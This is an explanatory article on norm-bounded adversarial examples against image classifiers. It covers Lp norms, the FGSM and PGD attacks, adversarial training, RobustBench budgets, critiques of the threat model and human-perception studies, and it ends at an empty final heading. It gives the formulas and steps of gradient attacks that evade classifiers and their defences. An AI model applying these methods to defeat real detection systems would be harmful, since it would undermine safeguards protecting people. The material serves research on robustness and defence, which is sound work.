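# Norm-bounded threat models and the boundaries between classes of adversarial example

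## What is a norm-bounded attack?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. In the best-known cases, an attacker slightly changes the pixel values of a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly, and the classifier then mislabels it even though it looks the same to a person. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies such attacks as "evasion", meaning that the attacker changes only the input, not the trained model.

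*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker built to cause a mistake. Much of the literature it surveyed used the term more narrowly, for an input made by slightly changing one that the model had handled correctly.

In a norm-bounded attack, the attacker may make any change to an input whose size stays within a fixed limit. A norm is a formula that measures the size of a change as a single number, and the limit defines which changes count as small. Researchers came to speak of "L-infinity attacks" and "L2 attacks" as separate kinds, named after the norm that sets the limit. They have long debated whether these kinds reflect real differences in how models fail or only the limits that researchers chose.

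### Measuring a change

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has three, for red, green and blue, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. Ordinary image files store each number as one of 256 values, so the smallest possible change on this scale is 1/255. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, is 32 by 32 pixels, so it consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

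A classifier is a function from such a list to a label. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), a neural network turns the image x into one score per class. The scores sum to 1, and the label is the class with the highest score.

Now take a grey picture with three pixels, (0.5, 0.2, 0.9), and suppose an attacker turns it into (0.6, 0.2, 0.7). The change, written δ, is (0.1, 0, −0.2). Four norms measure it in four ways:

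- L0 counts the values that changed: ‖δ‖₀ = the number of i with δᵢ ≠ 0. Here it is 2.
- L1 adds up the sizes of the changes: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|. Here it is 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3.
- L2 is the straight-line distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). Here it is √(0.01 + 0.04), about 0.22.
- L-infinity, or L∞, is the largest single change: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. Here it is 0.2.

The formula ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) gives L1 when p is 1 and L2 when p is 2, and it approaches L∞ as p grows. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change does not double the count, but people call it one anyway. In colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changed, while other researchers count each changed colour value.

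Which of two changes is bigger depends on the norm. The changes (0.3, 0, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) both have an L1 size of 0.3, but the second is three times as large as the first under L0, a bit over half as large under L2 (0.17 against 0.30), and a third as large under L∞. A tight L0 limit therefore restricts an attacker to changing a few input values, though each can change a lot, while a tight L∞ limit allows small changes to every value.

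### The threat model and the ball

A size limit means little without the rest of the threat model, which is the stated set of assumptions about an attacker. A threat model normally covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*).

The attacker may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, from black-box attackers, who can at most send it inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between. Work on defences mostly assumes a white-box attacker, following an old rule in cryptography that a design should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

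The norm enters with capabilities. The attacker may swap the image x for any image x′ in the norm ball around it:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε }

Here ε (epsilon) is the budget, and the values of x′ must also stay between 0 and 1. Only the L2 ball is round. With three pixels, the L∞ ball is a cube, and the L1 ball is an eight-sided solid with its corners on the axes.

A threat model also determines what counts as breaking a defence. Suppose a defence's designers claim that it resists L2 changes up to 1.5, and someone fools it with an L∞ change below 0.1. Carlini and colleagues consider this useful research because it shows that the defence may have limited practical value, but they don't count it as a break because the designers never claimed to cover that case. Much of the later work on attack classes consists of such findings.

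The usual score for a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly for every allowed change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard around it. As a formula:

robust accuracy = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ min over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of 1( f(x + δ) = y ) ]

1(…) equals 1 when the classifier f gives the right label y and 0 when it does not. The minimum takes the worst point in the ball around each image, and E averages over images. If a model classifies 90 of 100 unmodified images correctly, but misclassifies at least one point in the ball around 40 of those 90, its robust accuracy is 50%. The proportion of each ball that is misclassified does not affect this figure.

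### Searching the ball

Nobody can check every point in a ball with 3,072 dimensions, and computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in general. Attackers use the model's gradient to search for points that the model misclassifies. Training a network requires a loss L, a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the right label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each of the image's 3,072 values, how fast the loss rises as that value rises.

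The simplest attack of this kind is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes a single step:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the image.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, plus or minus.
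4. Move every value by the full budget ε in the direction of its sign.

In symbols, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), where θ denotes the network's parameters. In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the label they want and subtracts the step.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, to explain why such a crude step works. If the attacker moves each of n values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. With ε = 8/255, n = 3,072 and m = 0.01, the shift is about 0.96, although no value has moved by more than about 3% of its range. The shift grows with n even though the L∞ size of the change stays the same. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, FGSM finds the exact worst case. A logistic regression model that separated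 handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had a 99% error rate under attack at ε = 0.25. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that they are close enough to linear for the same explanation to apply. A network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of its attacked images at the same ε.

One big step can still overshoot when the loss surface bends. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. The version in Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, starts at a random point in the ball and then repeats

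xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves any point that has left the ball back to the nearest point inside. For an L∞ ball that just means clipping each value to within ε of where it started. On CIFAR-10 they used steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255.

The step takes a different form in other norms. *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (Araujo, Meunier and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule, which is to take the move of size 1, in the chosen norm, that lines up best with the gradient. Suppose the gradient at three pixels is (0.8, −0.1, 0.3). In L∞ the best move is (1, −1, 1), which changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down. In L2 it is the gradient scaled to length 1, roughly (0.93, −0.12, 0.35). In L1 it is (1, 0, 0), which changes only the most sensitive pixel. The choice of norm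 therefore determines which images an attack produces even before the perturbation reaches its budget.

Measured robust accuracy depends heavily on the choice of attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack, and it correctly labelled 87.3% of unmodified images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. The stronger attacks found errors in the same network that the weaker ones had missed. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and how loose that bound is remains a matter of judgement. For a handful of images, the same group ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points each and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. From this and similar runs, they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a sequence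 of four attacks in which each runs only on the images that survived the previous ones.

A certificate is a proof that the model's label stays the same everywhere in a stated region around an input. Certificates therefore give a lower bound on robust accuracy that no stronger attack can later disprove.

### Training against the attack

The most widely studied defence, adversarial training, puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of training images, the trainer attacks the current network, replaces the images with the attacked versions, keeps the correct labels, and updates the parameters on those. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

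min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. If training could bring the maximum loss close to zero for every image, no change within the ball would fool the network.

In practice, adversarial training gives only partial robustness, and the result depends on how well the inner problem of finding the worst perturbation within the bound is solved. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an even mix of clean digits and FGSM versions of them, and the error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped (86.2% errors), because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out, while an attacker's changes all push the output in the same direction. The 17.9% error rate applies only to FGSM, and robustness to FGSM does not always carry over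 to stronger attacks. When Mądry and colleagues later trained with FGSM at larger budgets, their networks learned to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD. Networks trained with PGD resisted both attacks.

Models have become more robust since then, but the most robust are less accurate on clean images than ordinary classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the models on the RobustBench leaderboard. The most robust one for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255 scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images, where the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%. Even with small photographs in ten classes, the model still misclassifies about a quarter of them when an attacker may change each value by about 3% of its range.

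The inner maximum in the min-max formula runs only over the ball, so training does not directly constrain the network's behaviour just outside it. How much this matters depends on what lies there, which is easy to work out for the two most common balls.

### Two balls that cross

RobustBench fixes the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 (about 0.031) for L∞ and 0.5 for L2. Here are three changes to a CIFAR-10 image, measured in all four norms:

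| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Within L∞ budget? | Within L2 budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 | yes | no |
| One value by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no | yes |
| Every value by 2/255 | 3,072 | 24.1 | 0.43 | 0.008 | yes | yes |

Changing every value by 8/255, the L∞ limit, gives an L2 size of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is about three and a half times the L2 limit of 0.5. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the L2 limit but is about sixteen times the L∞ limit. Such a change is always possible because any value between 0 and 1 is at least 0.5 away from one end of that range. A small enough change satisfies both limits, so the two balls overlap, but neither contains the other.

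Whether one ball contains the other depends on the budgets as well as the norms. The L2 ball would lie inside the L∞ ball if its budget were below 8/255, and would contain the L∞ ball if its budget were above 1.74. Between those values, each ball includes points outside the other. The nested case is trivial, as *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) points out, because a model that is robust throughout the larger ball is automatically robust in the smaller one.

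L2 and L∞ balls of equal volume overlap far less in high dimensions than in two-dimensional drawings. A disc and a square of equal area, centred on the same point, share about nine-tenths of that area. Araujo and colleagues proved that the shared fraction shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, and at 3,072 dimensions it is well under one part in a trillion.

That theorem depends heavily on the two balls having equal volume, though. For CIFAR-10, an L∞ ball with a budget of 0.03 has the same volume as an L2 ball with a budget of 0.8. With the more common L2 budget of 0.5, a random point in the L2 ball lands inside the L∞ ball roughly one time in five, but a random point in the L∞ ball practically never lands inside the L2 ball, because its L2 size is very close to 1.0.

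Attackers don't pick points at random, so the sizes of real attacks are better evidence than volumes. Araujo and colleagues measured these sizes on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, using L2 and L∞ budgets that enclose equal volumes. With L2 PGD, the largest change to any single value averaged 0.075, more than twice the L∞ budget. With L∞ PGD, the L2 size of the changes averaged 1.40, against an L2 budget of about 0.8. At these settings, a typical attack of either type exceeds the other's budget.

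### Norm, budget and starting image

A phrase like "robust at L∞ 8/255 on CIFAR-10" packs together three choices that somebody could have made differently.

The norm sets the shape of the allowed change, faint and everywhere or bold and local.

The budget limits the size of the change and has to suit the data. Mądry and colleagues allowed 0.3 for handwritten digits, which are nearly pure black and white, and about a tenth of that for the CIFAR-10 photographs. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey rectangle, so no classifier can do better than guess. Mądry and colleagues used this argument to challenge an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which only a weak attack could have produced. Most of these budgets have since become conventional. Bunzel counts 98 leaderboard models for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 20 at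 an L2 budget of 0.5.

The starting image gets the least attention. In nearly every defence paper that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed, the attacker receives a random image from the data and must modify it. They describe five levels of freedom an attacker might have, and only the two most restrictive give the attacker a starting image. In one, the change must be undetectable, and in the other, it must preserve the content. In the remaining three, attackers supply their own input. The input must look real in the first and carry some required content in the second, while the third has no conditions. For example, spammers who put advertisements into images to get past a filter create those images from scratch, so there is no original from which a norm could measure a change.

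## How did norm budgets become the standard, and do they describe real attackers?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) were the first to measure these changes with a norm. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they wanted to know whether networks generalize the way people assumed, and did not have spammers or any other attacker in mind. A network that labels a photograph correctly should give the same label to every image very close to it, because tiny changes do not normally alter what a picture shows. They found that networks often fail to do this, and named the images that expose the failure "adversarial examples".

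### From a distance to a budget

For an image x and a wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r, measured in L2, such that f(x + r) = l and every pixel value stayed between 0 and 1. They set no limit on the size of r. Finding the exact minimum is too hard when f is a deep network, so they approximated it by minimizing c‖r‖ plus the network's loss for label l, tuning the weight c so that the result received label l.

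This method gives a distance for each image, reported as a typical change per pixel value (the L2 size of the change divided by the square root of the number of values). For AlexNet, a leading photo classifier of the time, the distance averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. For handwritten digits, the average change needed to reduce accuracy to zero ranged from 0.058 to 0.14, depending on the model. Random noise was far less effective, and one network still labelled 51% of digits correctly under noise so heavy (a standard deviation of 1) that people could hardly read them.

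A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues switched to L∞. They argued that a classifier should not react to a change smaller than 1/255, because the camera or file format would round it away. Each value is rounded separately, so the natural limit is on the largest change to any one value.

That argument supports a budget of about 1/255. Goodfellow and colleagues kept to the equivalent of one brightness step when they attacked a photograph, but they used 0.25 for handwritten digits and justified it differently in a footnote. They wrote that each pixel of a digit is essentially ink or no ink, and that people can read the digits without difficulty after a change of that size. For CIFAR-10 they used 0.1 on rescaled images and didn't comment on the number. The two justifications set very different standards, because a change of 1/255 is invisible, while a change of 0.25 can leave a digit legible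 but visibly covered in grey speckle.

By 2016 three norms were in use, because another group had argued for L0. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and they left the search for a better one to future work. They attacked under all three norms because most earlier papers had used one of them, and because they wanted to break defensive distillation, whose designers had claimed security under L0 and L∞. This defence trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first, and its designers reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image under all three norms. Their reasoning helps explain why the norms lasted. Attackers have to use the defender's norm to claim a break, and the next defender then has to report results against the best published attacks.

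Mądry and colleagues turned the distance into a fixed budget. Their min-max formula requires a definite set of allowed changes, and specifying that set also lets a defender say exactly what a model should resist. They wrote that the set should capture which images look alike to people, but they used the L∞ ball, which they called a natural choice recently studied by Goodfellow and colleagues, and left fuller notions of similarity to later research. They gave no reason for choosing 0.3 on digits or 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The digit budget is close to the earlier 0.25 and below 0.5, the point at which an attacker can turn the whole image grey, but 0.2 or 0.4 would have met the same conditions. The CIFAR-10 budget is eight times what the camera argument supports.

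### How the numbers became rules

In June 2017 Mądry's group invited other researchers to attack their digit classifier in a public contest, the *MNIST challenge*, named after the standard collection of handwritten digits. An entry consisted of modified versions of all 10,000 MNIST test images, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3. The organizers ran a script that checked this limit and then measured the classifier's accuracy. An entry was invalid if it changed even one pixel by 0.31 or contained newly drawn digits. The group ran a similar contest for CIFAR-10.

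At first the organizers kept the classifier's parameters secret, so entrants had to develop attacks on other networks and hope they would also work on this one. The best such attack left accuracy at 92.76%. After the organizers released the parameters in October 2017, PGD with 50 random restarts brought accuracy down to 89.62%. Nearly four years of further entries lowered it only to 88.00%, and the contest closed in May 2022. Since many people tried hard to prove otherwise, this is good evidence that the classifier is robust at 0.3, though it is no evidence about changes that the rules excluded.

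Croce and colleagues extended this approach to the whole field with RobustBench. Weak attacks had made many defences look better than they were, across a literature of more than 3,000 papers, and a ranking is only useful if every defence is tested the same way. They chose L∞ and L2 because researchers had studied these norms most, and took the budgets from earlier papers. The two CIFAR-10 budgets also apply to CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. The L∞ budget for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, is 4/255. Their stated rationale is that no change within the budget should alter an image's true label. This rules out very large budgets, but an L2 budget of 0.4 would satisfy it as well as 0.5 does.

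RobustBench tests each model under the threat model that its designers trained it for. Croce and colleagues criticized an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for not doing so. The policy is fair to designers, who never claimed robustness under other threat models. It also makes the convention self-sustaining, because defenders train for the leaderboard's budget, which is in turn chosen to match their training.

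By 2021, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had become RobustBench's most commonly reported task, according to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021). The 8/255 budget is now so standard that in April 2026 RobustBench still noted that three CIFAR-100 entries used 0.031 (about 7.9/255) "instead of 8/255", a difference of about a tenth of one brightness step.

Researchers who published new defences in 2025 still scored them at 8/255 and 0.5. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to testing at a single budget. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they search for the smallest change to each image that causes an error. They then plot, for every possible budget, the share of images that need a larger change. Two models' curves can cross, so the model that does better at 8/255 may do worse at a larger budget.

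When Scionis and colleagues moved away from RobustBench's L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences changed rank by five places or more. On ImageNet, under L∞, all ten models moved by at least two places. The choice of budget, which nobody had justified in much detail, therefore partly determines which defence looks best. Scionis and colleagues propose ranking each model by how far its robustness curve falls below the best result that any model achieves at each perturbation size. They also propose including L0 and L1, because existing benchmarks do not cover attacks that change only a few values. Their method removes the dependence on one budget, but it still assumes that a norm is the right way to measure an attack.

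### The rules of the game

By 2018 some of the field's own researchers doubted that this work had much to do with security. Gilmer and colleagues, among them Ian Goodfellow, looked at well over fifty defence papers and found that many did not clearly define what the attacker could do. They inferred this from how each paper tested its defence, and found that nearly every paper assumed a norm-bounded attack on a randomly drawn image.

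The order of play was less clear, but most papers seemed to assume that the defender moves first and must withstand whatever attack follows. This favours the attacker, because if the attacker had to commit to a method first, the defender could collect examples of the attack and train on them. Spammers and spam filter operators, by contrast, take turns, so each can adapt to the other.

Gilmer and colleagues used their five levels of attacker freedom to compare these rules with real situations.

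| Kind of attack | What the attacker may submit | Real or plausible case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | Disguise that gets a banned person past a face-recognition camera and guards |
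| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

The pirate who streams a boxing match comes fairly close to the standard rules, because the match is a given starting point and the attacker has to get it past a copyright filter. But the viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they will put up with cropping, a wide border or a recording of a television screen. Pirates have used all of these, and some have hidden whole films inside 360-degree videos. People who post intimate pictures to harass someone are in a similar position, because the victim must remain recognizable but nobody needs to believe that the picture is unaltered.

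Malware authors have even more freedom. Their program must still run and do its damage, but they can rewrite everything else. Some already write viruses that encrypt their harmful part and randomize the code that decrypts it. Two of the defence papers assumed an attacker who starts from a random malicious program and changes only a few of the features that the defender's software extracts from it. Gilmer and colleagues found this implausible, since malware authors care about those features only when changing them helps.

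Defence papers most often motivated their work with the example of an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car fails to recognize it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that such an attacker has no need to keep the changes tiny, and could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of a different sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and always succeeds. A classifier that resists every change up to 8/255 does not help the car in that case. Signs also go missing without any attacker, so a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

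Subtlety would have some value in the licence plate example, because a driver who wants to fool a traffic camera would also like the plate to look normal to the police. But people can review the camera's photographs, and they could still read a plate that the software misreads. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in any photograph would defeat both the software and the reviewers.

Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example of a real product, service or system in which an attacker's changes would have to be undetectable. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, since it gives them deniability and may let them continue for longer, but if subtle changes fail, they can make more obvious ones. Even if undetectable changes were required somewhere, a norm would be a poor measure of what people can detect.

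The failed search by Gilmer and colleagues may have missed a case that someone with inside knowledge of a particular industry would have found. They described their cases as sketches and did not claim to understand every system they mentioned. Their evidence about actual attackers consists of examples, such as real image spam and the demonstrated attacks on the iPhone's face recognition, and doesn't show how often each method occurs. Still, the papers they criticized had called small perturbations a serious security threat, so those papers needed to name a system under threat, and few discussed one at any length. Norm limits can also be realistic. Gilmer and colleagues exempted an older paper on spam detection from their criticism because it had given a realistic justification for its L0 limit.

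### Attackers who ignore the ball

The standard rules also leave out an attack that requires no skill. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. People had already done something like this to Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. They posted its mistakes on Twitter, including one involving a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

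Adversarial training can make this attack easier. It raised the error rate of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network on unmodified images from 4.8% to 12.7%.

Gilmer and colleagues also attacked Mądry's MNIST model, which nobody had broken within its L∞ bound. They altered only the background, leaving each digit and a two-pixel margin around it unchanged. The digits remained easy to read, but the model misclassified all of them. In a second attack, they drew a line across the image at a random angle. This attack needed no access to the model's parameters and took a median of six tries to cause a mistake. A larger budget would not have helped the defence, because an L∞ ball big enough to contain the altered backgrounds would also contain images of other digits.

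Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about what follows from errors on ordinary images, and the paper includes his dissent. In his view, the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and reuse them against other models. The images that FGSM produces make up a vanishingly small part of all possible images, yet nearly all of them fool an undefended network. He proposed that designers choose between models according to how often they expect attackers to appear. If a share q of all inputs comes from attackers, the overall error rate is

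(1 − q) × (error rate on clean images) + q × (error rate under attack)

Mądry's robust CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 12.7% of clean images and 54.2% of images attacked with 20 steps of PGD. The same network with ordinary training misclassifies 4.8% of clean images. If the ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong, the robust one has a lower overall error rate only when more than about 15% of inputs are attacked. In Goodfellow's example of another defence, adversarial logit pairing, the threshold was 7.1%.

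This is a sensible way to decide, but it depends on the share q, which is very hard to know. That share includes only attackers who stay within the ball, not pirates who crop their videos or vandals who knock over signs. If the cases that Gilmer and colleagues collected are at all typical, most real attackers resemble these pirates and vandals.

### Replies to the criticism

Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, wrote the best-known reply in 2019. They conceded that the norm-bounded model is "highly limited" and does not perfectly match real threats, but defended it on two grounds.

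One argument for norm budgets is precision. A scientific claim must be refutable, and a single counterexample refutes the claim that a model resists all L∞ changes of up to 8/255 to a given image. The claim that a model resists "realistic" changes is much harder to test. This is a good argument for stating a threat model exactly, but it does not favour norm balls over other exact sets, such as all rotations of up to 30 degrees. Gilmer and colleagues' example of good practice also addressed a specific threat. The designers of a spam filter noticed that spammers were misspelling telltale words, and built the filter to withstand that trick.

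An exact definition also did not guarantee reliable measurements. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences whose reported robustness did not hold up against later attacks. AutoAttack has since made such mistakes less likely, so the argument from precision is stronger now than in 2019.

The other argument for norm budgets is that a model that fails inside a small ball will "almost certainly" fail against realistic attackers too. A pirate who can crop a video can also change each pixel value by 3%, so the pirate could use any error inside the ball. This seems right about the changes that people who upload digital files can make, but they must still find the error. PGD requires access to the model's gradients. Other attacks may need many attempts, and a social network might ban someone after the first prohibited picture.

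The argument is weaker where attackers do not control the model's input directly. A vandal with stickers can't set individual pixel values in a car's camera. A malware author may be unable to change a chosen feature without breaking the program. Carlini and colleagues themselves noted that attackers may struggle to work out which features a malware detector uses. In such cases, some errors inside the norm ball may be impossible for a real attacker to trigger.

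Even where the argument works, it is only a reason to worry about models that are not robust to small norm-bounded changes. Croce and colleagues call such robustness necessary but not sufficient. If a system's attackers have easier methods available, the argument gives no reason to think that raising robust accuracy at 8/255 from 60% to 75% makes the system safer, and the improvement may come with more errors on ordinary images.

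Other researchers avoid the objection by making no claim about security. Carlini and colleagues list two motives other than security. The first is worst-case testing. If a system fails once in a billion random situations, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas an adversary who searches for it may find it quickly. But the search covers only the changes that the threat model allows. A model that resists every change within 8/255 may still fail in fog or glare, which can change pixel values by far more than that.

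The second motive is to compare machines with people. On some tasks, networks classify clean images more accurately than people do, yet changes that hardly affect a person can reduce a network's accuracy to chance. Networks must therefore rely on something different from what people use to recognize objects. This conclusion doesn't require an attacker, and any budget that leaves the image easy for people to recognize would support it, so it matters little here that 8/255 is arbitrary.

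Gilmer and colleagues accepted this kind of justification and recommended that researchers adopt it openly. They also explained that norm balls are convenient for studying learning because every image close enough to a labelled photograph should have the same label, so researchers can test a model on endless new images without paying anyone to label them. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post about their paper, suggests that the method is popular because anyone can write the problem down in one short equation and work on it without knowing anything about a particular application. This is speculation, but it fits a history in which each group adopted its norm largely because the previous group had used it.

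Gilmer and colleagues say that the 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy treated norm-bounded attacks as a toy problem, chosen because results would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that its solution would also help with harder problems. By 2018 Gilmer and colleagues thought this hope was failing, because the best defences trained on the test metric and did not seem to resist other kinds of attack. They had little evidence at that point, only an earlier study that attacked Mądry's MNIST model under other norms and their own experiments with lines and backgrounds on the same model.

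## Does a small norm mean the picture looks the same?

A norm budget rests on the assumption that every image inside the ball still shows what the original showed. Researchers who use a norm to stand for "looks the same to a person" also need the reverse to be true, that images which look alike are close together in the norm. Both assumptions fail, for different reasons.

### Images that look alike but lie far apart

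Engineers who compress and restore images ran into the mismatch between norms and appearance before anyone studied adversarial examples. Their usual measure is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between matching pixels, which ranks changes to an image in the same order as L2. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, slightly shifted, rotated or zoomed a portrait of Einstein. The copies looked almost unchanged, but their errors ranged from 577 to 873, equivalent to changing every pixel by 24 to 30 of the 255 brightness steps. The errors were large because a norm compares pixels at the same position, so moving the whole picture a little counts as a change nearly everywhere.

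A rotated and shifted image can resemble its original and still fall far outside the usual norm budgets. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two CIFAR-sized photographs, a dog and a horse, that other researchers had rotated and shifted until a classifier mislabelled them. Each still resembled its original, but at least 3,010 of its 3,072 values had changed. The L2 distance was at least 15.83 and the L∞ distance at least 0.87, both roughly 30 times the standard CIFAR-10 budgets.

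Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether any norm matches what people notice. If one did, a just-noticeable change would have the same size in that norm whatever its pattern. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a change to a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, and stopped when they could just see a difference. The analysis covered the 42 of 68 participants who passed attention checks.

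Sen and colleagues compared two patterns that each changed the red value of 288 pixels in a picture of a cat. At equal strength, the two patterns have the same size in every Lp norm. But the median participant noticed the change at 62 brightness steps when the pixels were scattered at random, and at 37 when they lay around the cat's eyes. This difference counts against every Lp norm as a measure of what people notice. L3, which is rarely used, came closest to the participants' judgements, and three measures that are not pixel norms did not fit them either. The participants had just seen the original, which a real inspector may never see, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to real inspections.

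Sen and colleagues also looked at why researchers used norms. Of 32 papers they surveyed, 27 measured attacks with a pixel norm. About half of those did so because earlier papers had, and another fifth assumed without evidence that norms match perception.

Under the same norm and budget, some attacks are much easier to see than others. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks on models that process both images and text, all with an L∞ budget of 16 brightness steps. Ten people each viewed 40 attacked images and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from two others. Since everyone had to pick half, these figures rank the attacks by visibility but don't show how many people would notice them unprompted.

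### Images that lie close but look different

Wang and Bovik made six more copies of the Einstein portrait, all with errors between 306 and 313, so they were at nearly the same L2 distance from the original. One was slightly brighter, another had more contrast, and the rest were blurred, compressed or noisy. Their visual quality varied greatly. All six were closer to the original in L2 distance than the shifted and rotated copies.

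A change with a small norm can still be easy to see, partly because norms don't depend on the sign of each pixel's change. Adding 20 brightness steps to every pixel makes a picture a little brighter, while randomly adding or subtracting 20 at each pixel covers it in grain, yet both changes have the same norm. Norms also don't depend on the picture being changed, although the same noise is obvious on a smooth cheek and hard to see on patterned cloth.

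These pictures do not show that a small change can alter the label, because a blurred picture of Einstein still shows Einstein. Sharif and colleagues tested whether a small change can do so in three online studies, one per norm. Each participant saw 25 images and chose one of ten labels for each. One group saw unmodified images, a second saw images altered to fool a network, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount but designed to mislead people as well. The networks were the robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers that Mądry and colleagues had trained.

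For L0, a team member edited 75 digits by hand in a photo editor, with live feedback from the network, and tried to change as few pixels as possible. The edits changed 4.48% of pixels on average, slightly less than the 4.90% changed by a standard automated attack. For L2 and L∞, the team ran gradient attacks on 100 photographs and steered the attacks using structural similarity, a score that compares brightness, contrast and local pattern. They kept the score high for images shown to the second group of participants and low for those shown to the third. The table shows how often participants chose the correct label.

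| Norm and data | Size of change | Unmodified | Designed to fool the network | Designed to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 result is the clearest. The majority vote was wrong on all 75 hand-edited digits. Participants were nearly as confident as those who saw the originals (4.19 against 4.47 on a five-point scale), so they were seeing a different digit rather than struggling to read a damaged one.

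The photograph results need more care because the budgets were large. An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the RobustBench budget, and an L∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues chose 6 themselves because they found no accepted upper limit for L2, and they took 0.1 from Goodfellow and colleagues. They acknowledged that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds. The three studies had 201, 99 and 99 participants, which makes 399, although the published abstract gives 299.

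### When the true label changes

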